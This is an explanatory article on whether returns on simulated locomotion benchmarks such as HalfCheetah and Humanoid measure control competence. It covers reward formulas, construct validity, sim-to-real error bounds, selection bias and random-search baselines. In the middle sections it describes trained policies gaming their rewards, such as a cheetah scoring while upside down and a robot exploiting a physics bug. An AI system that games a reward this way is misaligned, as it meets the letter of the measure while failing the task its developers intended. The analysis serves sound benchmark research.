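# Whether high returns on simulated locomotion benchmarks measure control competence

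## The benchmarks, the score, and what a high score is taken to show

A simulated locomotion benchmark is a set of tasks in which a learning algorithm has to make a jointed body move, usually forward and as fast as possible. A program called a physics engine simulates the body's movements and contacts. The algorithm learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the body senses into motor commands. It tries motor commands, receives a numerical reward at every step, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The total reward a policy collects in one run is its return, which is the benchmark's score.

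Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, have compared their algorithms on these tasks for about a decade, and scores have risen a lot. But some high-scoring policies have very odd gaits, some fall when pushed, and some stop working in a different physics engine or on a physical robot. So people disagree about whether the score measures control competence, the ability to keep a body moving as intended.

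### Bodies, steps and episodes

HalfCheetah, one of the most heavily used bodies, is a flat two-legged figure confined to a vertical plane, so it can move forward or backward and tip over, but it cannot fall sideways. The Farama Foundation's reference page for the task, *Half Cheetah*, lists nine body parts and eight joints. Six of the joints have motors, at the thigh, shin and foot of the back and front legs. At each step the policy receives 17 numbers for the body's height and tilt, the joint angles, and the matching velocities. It outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, which the engine applies as torques (twisting forces) at the six motorized joints. The engine then advances the simulation by 0.05 seconds. An episode starts from a slightly randomized pose and lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time.

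The other standard bodies work the same way with different shapes. In their current versions they are:

| Body | Shape | Motors | Can a fall end the episode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, in a vertical plane | 3 | yes |
| HalfCheetah | two legs, in a vertical plane | 6 | no |
| Walker2d | two legs, in a vertical plane | 6 | yes |
| Ant | four legs, in three dimensions | 8 | yes |
| Humanoid | two legs and two arms, in three dimensions | 17 | yes |
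| Swimmer | a chain of three links in a fluid | 2 | no |

Several of these bodies are older than the benchmarks. HalfCheetah comes from a 2009 article by Paweł Wawrzyński on a cat-like robot that learns to run. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) traces Hopper to a 2011 paper by Erez and colleagues. MuJoCo, the physics engine that simulates nearly all of these bodies, followed in 2012. In 2016 the company OpenAI released Gym, a library that gave many such tasks one simple interface, and within two years its locomotion tasks were the usual test for algorithms that output continuous motor commands. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) already called them the de facto benchmark when it introduced an alternative, which runs on the same engine and has a counterpart for every Gym body except Ant. The Farama Foundation now maintains OpenAI's library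 as Gymnasium. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) counts eleven MuJoCo tasks in it, a few of which involve balancing or reaching rather than locomotion.

Towers and colleagues also distinguish two ways an episode can stop, which older software treated as one. An episode terminates when the body reaches a state that ends the task, such as lying on the floor, and is truncated when time runs out. A Hopper that topples at step 200 loses whatever it could have earned in the remaining 800 steps. HalfCheetah never terminates, so a cheetah that falls over keeps collecting reward in whatever position it lands.

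### The reward and the return

Most of the Gym locomotion rewards have the same three parts:

$$r_t = w_f\, v_t + w_h\, h_t - w_c\, \lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

Here $v_t$ is the forward speed during step $t$, $h_t$ is 1 while the body is "healthy" and 0 otherwise, $a_t$ is the list of motor commands, and the three $w$'s are fixed weights. "Healthy" roughly means staying up. For Hopper, this means being roughly upright; for Ant, it means keeping the torso within a set range of heights. In *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the formula for Hopper has all three terms, the one for Humanoid adds a penalty for hard contacts, and the one for HalfCheetah has only the speed and effort terms.

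The return of one episode is the plain sum of its rewards, $G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$. Starting poses vary and some policies act partly at random, so a policy's real score is the expected value of $G$. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) defines the problem as choosing the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, given that the next state depends on the current state, the command and a random disturbance. The learner does not know the rule that produces the next state, so it can only run episodes and observe the results.

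In an invented HalfCheetah episode, the reward at each step is the speed in metres per second minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared motor commands. The cheetah takes 20 steps to get going, averaging 2 metres per second, with squared commands that sum to 4.0 per step. Those steps earn an average of 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 points, for a total of 32. Over the other 980 steps, it averages 5 metres per second and the squared commands sum to 3.0 per step. Those steps earn an average of 5 − 0.3 = 4.7 points, for a total of 4,606. The return for the whole episode is 4,638.

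There is a shorter way to the same number, and it says more about what the score contains. Speed during a step is the distance covered divided by 0.05 seconds, so when one adds up the speeds, all the intermediate positions cancel and only the start and the finish remain:

$$G = 20\,(x_{\text{end}} - x_{\text{start}}) - 0.1 \sum_t \lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

The invented cheetah earns 4,940 points for covering 247 metres and loses 302 for effort. Nothing else about its motion affects the score. The effort penalty is also small. A cheetah that drives all six motors at full power for the entire episode loses 600 points, which equals the reward for covering 30 metres.

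These figures are in the range that real experiments produce. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained four algorithms on HalfCheetah and got mean returns from about 1,250 (TRPO) to about 5,040 (DDPG). In a tuning log in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), changes such as a larger network and more exploration early in training raised the return from 3,512 to 7,622. With the standard weights, 7,622 corresponds to an average speed of roughly 8 metres per second.

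Returns are harder to interpret when the simulated body earns a bonus for staying upright. Hopper earns about one point per step this way, so a Hopper that stands still for the whole episode finishes with about 1,000. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG learned to do this, while TRPO averaged 2,965. Hopper can therefore earn about a third of a good score without hopping. The bonus is even larger on Humanoid.

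The DeepMind Control Suite uses a different scale. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so a 1,000-step episode can score at most 1,000. The cheetah's reward is its speed in metres per second divided by 10, and it stops rising at 10 metres per second. The invented sequence of speeds above would score 494 on this scale. Readers therefore need to know which benchmark family a HalfCheetah score comes from to interpret it.

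Published scores are usually averages of averages. *Application of linear regression and quasi-Newton methods to the deep reinforcement learning* (2025), for example, evaluates a policy by its mean return over 10 episodes, played without the random noise that the algorithm uses to explore. The reported curve is the mean of these evaluations over 8 separate training runs. Each run produces a different policy, so the curve describes the algorithm rather than any one policy.

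### Four claims that a high return may support

People use these numbers to argue for quite different things. It helps to separate four claims:

- (a) The policy maximizes this reward in this simulator.
- (b) The policy controls the body in this simulator even when something disturbs it, such as a push, a slope or a faulty sensor.
- (c) The policy's control carries over to other physics, meaning another physics engine or a physical robot.
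- (d) The algorithm that produced the policy is a good one, and would produce good policies for other problems.

Control competence means claim (b) in the narrow sense and both (b) and (c) in the wide sense. Much of the disagreement about these benchmarks arises because one person is defending the narrow sense, or only claim (a), while another is thinking of the wide sense.

Most papers that report the scores aim to show (d). *CARE-VI* (2026), which proposes a change to how algorithms estimate future reward, reports the highest mean return in all twelve of its combinations of base algorithm and MuJoCo task, and treats this as evidence for the method. No particular simulated robot matters to that argument. Voelcker and colleagues describe testing methods in this way as the normal purpose of a benchmark. An engineer with a specific robot builds a simulator of it to produce a controller, and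 checks the simulator against the robot, whereas a benchmark user produces controllers only to find out whether the method works, then discards them.

Still, papers often discuss the scores in terms that suggest competence. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) presents the DeepMind suite as a challenge to a robot's gait control and balance, and Towers and colleagues give the "need for precise control" as one reason the MuJoCo tasks are popular benchmarks. A reader could easily conclude that a policy with a top score has good balance. That would be claim (b), but an average return on flat, undisturbed ground does not directly measure balance.

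One of these claims can also be true while another is false. A policy might depend on the exact friction of the simulated floor for its speed and fail on any other floor. A more cautious policy might withstand every push but score lower, because caution reduces speed and the formula rewards distance. A good algorithm can also produce a policy that no robot could use, if the task it trained on was a poor model of a robot.

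### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because intelligence and anxiety can't be measured directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about what is being studied. The paper reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, so neglecting the question would not be unique to locomotion research.

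*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick the idea that validation applies to the inference drawn from a score, and that a test by itself is neither valid nor invalid. HalfCheetah could therefore be a sound basis for (d) and a hopeless one for (c). Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955, in a passage that *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes, that a test needs this kind of validation whenever people read it as a measure of a quality that is not "operationally defined" (defined by the measuring procedure itself).

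Claim (a) differs from the rest because it concerns the reward collected in this simulator, which is exactly what the return measures. A return averaged over enough episodes to even out the luck of the starting pose is therefore most of the evidence the claim needs. But a high return does not prove that the policy "maximizes" reward, because another policy might score higher. Henderson and colleagues report that in Swimmer, a body that curls up and flails gets a return of about 130. That beats the mean return of three of the four algorithms they tested, but TRPO averaged 214. Returns in the DeepMind suite have a ceiling of 1,000, which at least shows how much higher a score could be, but Gym's HalfCheetah has no such ceiling.

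For the other three claims, the return is a proxy and needs outside evidence to support it. Bean and colleagues list the usual kinds of evidence, which apply fairly easily to locomotion. Content validity depends on coverage, and fifty seconds in a straight line on a flat floor leaves out turning, stopping, slopes and recovery from a stumble. Predictive validity would require that policies with higher simulated returns also do better later, for example on a robot. Convergent validity would require the return to agree with other measures of the same ability, such as the distance covered under pushes.

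*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed to cover. A simulator is an extreme case because, with the random seed fixed, the invented cheetah will score 4,638 on every run.

### A cheetah on its back

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), a well-known essay on the failures of reinforcement learning, shows a HalfCheetah that learned to move forward while lying on its back, a case that challenges all of these definitions. Irpan guesses that this happened in steps. Under random commands, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to fall forward every time. A single burst of force then produced a backflip and a little more reward. Once the flip was a habit, shuffling along upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running.

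Irpan calls this a poor local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves although much better ones exist. He does not count it as reward hacking, a term he reserves for clever solutions that score higher than the intended one. In a case like this, the return correctly indicates poor control, at least to anyone who compares it with the return of a cheetah that runs.

A cheetah that moves fast on its back is a harder case, because the reward does not include the tilt of its body. The policy does receive the tilt, as one of its 17 inputs. If this cheetah covered 247 metres with the same effort as the invented runner, it would earn the same return, 4,638. It is unclear how often this happens. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) found that HalfCheetah tended to turn upside down as its speed rose, whereas *GEP-PG* (2018) found that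 a cheetah running too fast might fall, and that its score then dropped suddenly.

Arguably, this policy is competent at the task as written, and the reward is at fault. The formula rewards distance, and a learner that has access only to sensor readings and rewards has no way to know that feet matter. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues that for someone developing algorithms, it is unimportant whether the solution exploits a loophole, and that finding one is even a good sign. The inverted cheetah has already fallen over, so it may also be hard to destabilize. If the intended task was only to move forward, the policy might also pass a test of claim (b) that includes pushes.

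One can also say that the score fails to measure running. The Farama Foundation's page gives the goal as making the cheetah *run* forward as fast as possible, and people who cite a HalfCheetah score treat it as a measure of running. On this view, the number is correct but people misinterpret it, so the score lacks construct validity. Krakovna and colleagues also accept that the same ingenuity becomes a problem once the intended outcome matters.

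The two readings agree on every fact about the episode but differ over whether the formula or the sentence defines the task. For claim (a), the formula defines it, so the inverted cheetah succeeds. Competence includes doing the task "as intended", so the sentence has to count, and the cheetah fails. Claim (d) is less clear-cut. The episode shows that the algorithm can optimize, but whether that makes it a good algorithm for controlling robots depends on whether someone can write a reward that captures what people mean by "run".

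The standard cheetah task does not define when the cheetah counts as upside down, and researchers who wanted it upright have had to add their own rules. The 2020 control study gave tilt more weight in the reward and stopped the motion once the tilt passed 90 degrees. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) labels the cheetah's state irreversible beyond 120 degrees. *Habitats* (2026), in which a cheetah learned to crawl on its belly, used a reward that penalized orientation to suppress flipping.

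An odd gait does not by itself show failure, either. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people trained a HalfCheetah to move forward on one leg by choosing between clips of its behaviour. This was a success because they wanted that gait. Tassa and colleagues note that their humanoid can solve its tasks by running backwards or sideways, and they count these as solutions. Judging whether a movement is "as intended" requires knowing what was intended, preferably from a statement written before anyone saw the result.

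The cheetah's behaviour doesn't depend on faulty physics, since a real machine with the same shape and strong enough motors might thrash along on its back just as well. Krakovna and colleagues describe a different failure, in which a simulator bug let a robot that was supposed to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground. This is a simulator exploit, meaning behaviour that earns its reward from an error or approximation in the physics engine and would not earn it with real physics. A tilt penalty is enough to get the cheetah off its back, but even a reward that described walking perfectly would not remove the bug that let the other robot slide.

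## What theory says about scores earned by optimizing against one simulator

The robot that hooked its legs together earned its reward from a bug in one physics engine. But every engine only approximates real physics, so a policy's return in any simulator can differ from the return it would earn in reality. Researchers have proved several theorems about how large this difference can be. The theorems apply to any simulated task and bear mostly on claim (c), that control carries over to other physics.

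### How far apart the two returns can be

The theorems use a slightly different return from the benchmarks. They multiply the reward $t$ steps into a run by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. Learning algorithms usually do the same during training, often with $\gamma = 0.99$. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted return with $\gamma = 0.99$ is 100.

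Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, give the bound in a form that suits locomotion:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L\, \Delta$$

The gap is the absolute difference between the discounted returns that one policy earns in the simulator and in reality. $\Delta$ is the simulator's largest one-step error, which is the maximum distance, over all states and commands, between the real and simulated bodies one step after they start in the same state and receive the same command. $L$ limits how much the policy's return can vary with the starting state. If two states are a distance $d$ apart, the returns that the policy earns from them differ by at most $L \cdot d$.

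The proof adds up the errors from each step. After one step the simulated body is at most $\Delta$ from where the real one would be, which changes the rest of the return by at most $L\Delta$. Each later step can add the same error, discounted by another factor of $\gamma$, so the total is at most $\gamma L\Delta + \gamma^2 L\Delta + \dots$, which sums to the formula above. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the fraction is 0.99/0.01, or 99. For the undiscounted return of a 1,000-step episode, the same argument gives a factor of 999.

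With a factor of 99, even small simulator errors can make the guarantee very weak. In a hypothetical example, the reward lies between 0 and 1, and the return changes by up to 50 points for each radian of torso tilt. The engine misplaces the torso by at most 0.01 radians per step, a bit more than half a degree. The bound is then 99 × 50 × 0.01 = 49.5 points, so a policy with a simulated return of 80 might actually earn only 30.5. If the engine's error were twice as large, the bound would be 99 points, which would rule out almost nothing because returns only range from 0 to 100.

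Some of this looseness comes from the proof and some is unavoidable. Kearns and Singh proved the first result of this type, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It measures the simulator's error by how much of the next state's probability it puts in the wrong place. With 1% misplaced at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the lemma allows an error of 99 points out of 100. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) showed that the usual proof lets the misplaced probability add up to more than 1, and their corrected bound is about 50 points. They also constructed a case that reaches this bound, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. Their case compares a world where a state gives one point per step forever with one where every step also carries a 1% chance of moving to a state that never gives points again. A robot with a 1% chance per step of a fall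 it can't recover from would be an example, and a simulator that left out this risk would overstate the robot's return by a factor of about two.

The probability version doesn't suit deterministic engines, though. If two of them place a foot a micrometre apart, it counts their predictions as completely different. The distance version handles this case well, but it requires a finite $L$, which a trained locomotion policy may not have.

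Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, connect $L$ to the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, which measures how fast two runs that start from almost the same state drift apart. A small difference grows by a factor of about $e^{\lambda}$ per step. If $\lambda$ is below $-\ln\gamma$, or about 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting shrinks later rewards faster than the runs separate, and $L$ is finite. Above that threshold, Wang et al. can prove only a weaker kind of smoothness.

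Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for trained policies on the DeepMind suite. Policies trained with Dreamer V3 had exponents above the threshold: 0.03 for the running cheetah and between 0.13 and 0.17 for a two-legged walker, depending on whether it had to stand, walk or run. At 0.16, the value for walking, a small difference doubles about every four steps. In a test with a policy from another algorithm, changing the walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees produced clearly different motion after about 50 steps and quite different total rewards. Bodies that received no commands had exponents of zero, so the policies caused the sensitivity.

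The Dreamer V3 walking policies averaged 949 points out of 1,000, so this sensitivity is compatible with an excellent score. It doesn't necessarily cause failure in practice, because two walkers can be completely out of step with each other and still cover the same distance, but there is no guarantee. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) also need a finite $L$ in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*. They call this a strong assumption and note that not every real environment satisfies it.

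None of this shows that the real gap is large. A loose upper bound is compatible with a gap of zero, so we can't use it to confirm or dismiss a high score.

### Small errors on average, large errors where the policy goes

The formula of Lei and colleagues uses the largest error over all states, including those that no policy would reach. Luo and colleagues prove a version with the same factor in which $\Delta$ is the average error over the states that the policy visits. Yu and colleagues proved an exact formula in 2020, which *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) restates for use with heart pumps. In this formula, the gap is the discounted sum of the amounts by which the simulated next step overstates the value of the real one at each state that the policy visits in the simulator.

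A good physics engine presumably has small errors during ordinary walking, but the average in the theorem covers the states this policy visits, and optimization changes which states those are. Suppose an engine is off by 0.001 units in 99% of the situations that come up in ordinary walking, and by 0.1 units in the remaining 1%, where two legs press into each other. Its average error during ordinary walking is about 0.002. For a policy that spends 80% of its time with its legs pressed together, the same engine has an average error of about 0.08, forty times as much.

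Training tends to produce policies that exploit the simulator's errors. The algorithm makes commands more likely when they lead to errors that add reward, and less likely when they lead to errors that cost reward. Over many updates the policy drifts toward the errors in its favour, which the algorithm treats no differently from real improvements in gait. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma that includes both the model's error on the data used to build it and, to account for this problem, a separate term for how far the policy being evaluated has moved from the policy that collected those data. A match between an engine and recordings of normal walking is therefore weak evidence that the engine is accurate for a policy that moves differently.

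### Why the winner's score is too high

Picking the best-scoring of several finished policies can also inflate the score, even when nothing drifts. Suppose two policies are each worth 10 points, and the simulator's score for each is off by +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the higher score is 11 three times out of four and 9 only when both errors are negative. The winner's score therefore averages 10.5, half a point above its true value.

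Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, brought this idea into robot learning from the optimization literature, where Hobbs and Hepenstal had proved a version for linear programs in 1989. They called it simulation optimization bias. Their 2018 formula actually describes how far the chosen policy falls short of the best possible one. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, renamed that quantity the optimality gap and defined the bias as

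$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta} \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

$\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $\xi$ for the physical settings, such as masses and friction. $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the policy's expected return under those settings, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is its average over $n$ randomly drawn sets of them. The first term is the score from optimizing on the drawn settings, averaged over many draws. The second is the best that any single policy can do across all settings. The first can't be smaller, because the optimizer can tailor the policy to the drawn settings (this is Jensen's inequality). The bias shrinks as $n$ grows, which is an argument for domain randomization, the practice of varying the simulator's settings during training.

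Muratore and colleagues also tried their policies on two physical rigs without legs, one balancing a ball on a tilting plate and the other a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single set of physical settings had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained on varied settings mostly worked. We would expect this result if the simulated scores were inflated, but it doesn't measure the inflation, because a policy can also fail on hardware when the simulator is wrong and no selection has taken place.

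### One hundred candidates

A larger example shows how much harm the bias does. Suppose someone trains 100 policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. Each score is the sum of the policy's true value and the simulator's error. The true values and errors are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).

The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead over the mean, and the winner's true value is about 1.77.

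| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

So the winner's score is twice what it should be, but choosing by score was still a good idea. A candidate picked at random is worth 0 on average, and the winner gets 71% of the way from there to the best policy in the batch. Searching harder increases the overstatement in absolute terms, but it also finds better policies. In this case, it is a mistake to dismiss simulated scores because they are inflated or to take them at face value.

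Rerunning the winning policy in the same simulator doesn't correct its score, because the error in this example comes from the simulator and inflates that policy's score by the same amount every time. Detecting the error requires testing the policy under different physics.

In actual training, unlike in a draw of 100 independent candidates, neighbouring policies resemble each other and probably share many of their errors. An error that all of them share raises every score equally, so it doesn't affect which policy is chosen. But an algorithm that increases reward in small steps can reach errors that random draws would almost never hit.

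### When a few errors are enormous

The reassuring result in that example depends on the shape of the error distribution. If errors are normally distributed, extreme ones are so rare that a very high score usually reflects some real quality as well. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the probability of an error falls much more slowly as its size increases, and the largest of many errors can be far larger than the rest.

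The difference is clear when the simulator scores 99 of the 100 candidates without error and the last one exploits a bug worth 20 points. That candidate scores around 20, while the best of the others reaches about 2.5, so it practically always wins. Since the bug has nothing to do with how well the policy walks, that policy's true value is 0 on average. Choosing the top scorer is therefore no better on average than choosing at random, even though the simulator scored 99 policies perfectly.

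Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They write the score as true value plus an independent error and consider only candidates above some threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the true value, then raising the threshold eventually makes the survivors' average true value fall back and approach that of the whole population. If the error has light enough tails and true value has no ceiling, the survivors' average true value grows without limit.

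Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, the networks used to score a language model's answers during training. The ones they tested looked light-tailed, but that result is not evidence about errors in contact physics. There is some reason to worry about Gym's locomotion tasks in particular, because their speed reward has no ceiling, so a glitch that flings the body across the floor earns reward in proportion to the distance. Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards, which the DeepMind suite uses, can prevent the catastrophe. A cap limits the reward a bug can earn, although a cheetah that reaches 10 metres per second through a bug would still get the same full reward as one that runs at that speed.

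The theorems about selection also assume that error and true value are independent, which the paper says is probably false in practice. In locomotion, faster gaits involve harder impacts, which a physics engine may well simulate less accurately. Whether this makes selection more or less useful depends on whether the fastest policies in the simulator are also among the best in reality.

### Telling good policies apart

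Even well-behaved errors can make a score useless for some purposes. When the errors are independent of the true values, the correlation between score and truth is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance of the errors. With both at 1, as in the batch of 100, the correlation is about 0.71. If one picks two policies from that batch, the score puts them in the right order 75% of the time.

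That batch might range from policies that fall over at once to policies that run. Now suppose all of the candidates have finished training and can run, so the variance of their true values is only 0.1, while the simulator is as inaccurate as before. The correlation between score and true value falls to about 0.30, and the score orders 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates is now only 30% of the way from an average candidate to the best one in true value.

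When only good policies are compared, the differences between them become smaller than the simulator's errors, even though the simulator is no less accurate. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Returns can therefore distinguish policies that walk from policies that fall without showing which of two good walkers is better. For the same reason, a high correlation between return and control competence across a very mixed set of policies doesn't imply a high correlation among the top few.

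Engineers often have to choose among policies with similar simulated scores. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In one run, the reward peaked after about 3,000 rounds of training, dipped, and then stayed within a band until round 20,000. Any of the later policies might be the one to put on the robot, and the score alone might not be enough to identify it. Khor and Weng describe the usual way of choosing as "cherry-picking", in which people try high-scoring policies on the hardware until one works well. They also measured rank correlations between simulated and real performance, which belong with the other robot studies.

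The calculation assumes that the errors stay as large as before. Policies from late in the same run may be so alike that they share most of their errors. If the error variance also fell to 0.1, the correlation would return to 0.71.

If no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the policy with the highest score is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best candidate, and it is certain to be the best if the best candidate's true lead exceeds $2\varepsilon$. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves this for agents that choose between machine learning experiments, and Lobel and Parr get the same factor of two for a policy optimized in an inaccurate simulator. If scores on the DeepMind scale are accurate to within 25 points, a true lead of more than 50 points guarantees that the best policy also scores highest. Policies that have all converged to between 930 and 950 don't have such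 a lead.

### Sizes that nobody can derive

All of these results depend on quantities that the theorems don't specify: $\Delta$ in the first bound, the spread and tail weight of the errors in the selection examples, and $\varepsilon$ in the last guarantee. Each quantity compares an engine with reality, so running the engine alone isn't enough to measure it. Theory also can't predict how easily a learning algorithm will find the errors that raise its score. A large error in a posture that no policy reaches is harmless, but a small error that adds reward at every footfall could account for most of a score.

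Stronger guarantees require additional assumptions. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that a policy trained on randomized simulators can lose much less than the general bounds allow, with a loss that grows more slowly than the length of the episode. The proof requires the set of simulators to be finite or to satisfy a smoothness condition. Lei and colleagues prove that a mixture of engines beats any single one, but they assume that reality is closer to the mixture than to any engine in it.

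Muratore and colleagues' method for estimating the optimality gap during training has a similar limit. It compares a policy with others trained on different randomly drawn settings and stops training once the estimated gap is small enough. This works for uncertainty about masses or friction within one engine. In 2018 they also trained policies in the Vortex engine and tested them in Bullet, after matching the two as closely as they could. The policies did worse in Bullet, though randomized training reduced the drop. Muratore and colleagues point out that switching engines breaks an assumption behind the estimate, because the two engines process friction coefficients differently and the same coefficient no longer represents the same friction.

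## Linear policies, random search and fixed rhythms on the standard tasks

Looking for the simplest policy that can earn a benchmark score is one way to find out what the score requires. If a policy that lacks some ability scores well, the score can't be evidence of that ability. On the standard bodies, researchers have tried policies without a neural network, policies that don't sense whether the body is upright, and policies that can only run each motor at full power.

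### Augmented Random Search

A linear policy computes each motor command as a fixed weighted sum of the sensed values. HalfCheetah has 17 sensed values and six motors, so its whole policy is a matrix of 6 × 17 = 102 numbers. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained policies of this kind with a method they called Augmented Random Search (ARS). The basic version starts with a matrix $M$ of zeros and repeats these steps:

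1. Draw $N$ random matrices $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ of the same shape as $M$.
2. For each one, run an episode with the policy $M + \nu\delta_k$ and another with $M - \nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ is a small number. Call the two returns $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
3. Multiply each $\delta_k$ by $r_k^+ - r_k^-$, average the results, and add a small multiple of the average to $M$.

If adding a perturbation to the matrix gives a return of 300 and subtracting it gives 260, the matrix moves in the direction of the perturbation by an amount proportional to 40. If the returns are reversed, it moves equally far in the opposite direction. Mania and colleagues note that this algorithm is at least 50 years old and that several research communities have rediscovered it.

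They made three additions:

- **Scaling by the spread of returns.** ARS divides each update by $\sigma_R$, the standard deviation of the returns that went into it. On Humanoid, returns vary more and more as training goes on, because a small change to a good policy can make the body fall early. Without the scaling, updates at round 300 would be about a thousand times larger than at the start.
- **Normalizing the sensed values.** ARS subtracts each value's running average and divides by its running standard deviation. Otherwise, a value that ranges from 90 to 100 would affect the commands far more than one that ranges from −1 to 1. Mania and colleagues couldn't train a linear policy for Humanoid without this.
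- **Keeping the best directions.** ARS ranks the perturbations by the better of their two returns and uses only the top $b$ of them. This mostly helped on Walker2d and Ant, where the method had been slow.

With all three, and with $\alpha$ as the step size, the update is

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R} \sum_{k=1}^{b} \left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\delta_k$$

### What the linear policies scored

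The paper compares the number of episodes that ARS needed to reach a given return with published figures for TRPO, an established deep method:

| Body | Return to reach | Episodes, ARS | Episodes, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 427 | never reached it |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 73,500 |
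| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | unknown |

The best linear policies scored 11,600 on Humanoid and 11,389 on Walker2d, well above any score Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. Each figure is an average over 100 episodes, so it is a reliable estimate of that policy's average return. But each policy was the best from a search over many training settings and three random seeds, and a typical run scored lower.

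ARS also lost some comparisons by wide margins. After 10 million steps on HalfCheetah, its return was 5,024, while SAC (soft actor-critic, a widely used deep algorithm) had reached about 11,500. On Walker2d, ARS had reached 894 after one million steps, against about 3,500 for PPO, another standard deep algorithm. By five million steps it had reached 4,205 and was ahead of SAC, so the ranking depended on when training stopped. Mania and colleagues estimated the deep methods' figures from published graphs. They also tuned ARS on the same three seeds they used to score it, which favours ARS. They make the same criticism of the whole field, arguing that anyone who tries enough settings on one task can make a method look efficient on it.

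Because ARS takes little compute, they could repeat the training with 100 seeds per task. About 70% of the runs succeeded on each task except Walker2d, where 20% did. Such variation between seeds makes it hard to compare algorithms. On Humanoid, some of the slower runs produced policies that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. The reward doesn't specify a gait, so all of these can earn high returns. In a blog post from the same year, Recht showed four humanoid gaits that passed 6,000 points and said none was particularly realistic. The 11,600-point policy had a "very goofy gait that might not work in reality".

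### Five points a step for staying up

Humanoid gives a bonus of 5 points per step for staying upright, about five times Hopper's, so a humanoid that stands still for a full episode scores 5,000 points minus a small effort penalty. If it topples forward at the very end, it scores slightly more than 5,000. Earlier papers had treated returns of 2,500 or 5,280 as the threshold for success. Mania and colleagues argued that these thresholds weren't meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000 instead. A humanoid that stays up throughout and scores 6,000 has still earned only about 1,000 points by moving, compared with about 6,600 for their best policy.

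The bonus also led ARS to settle, in many cases, on policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps, since any attempt to walk risked an early fall. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. They suspect that the task designers had included it to help policies that act partly at random, which can't stand completely still. The final scores are still comparable with those of other methods, but ARS was trained on a reward adjusted to encourage walking.

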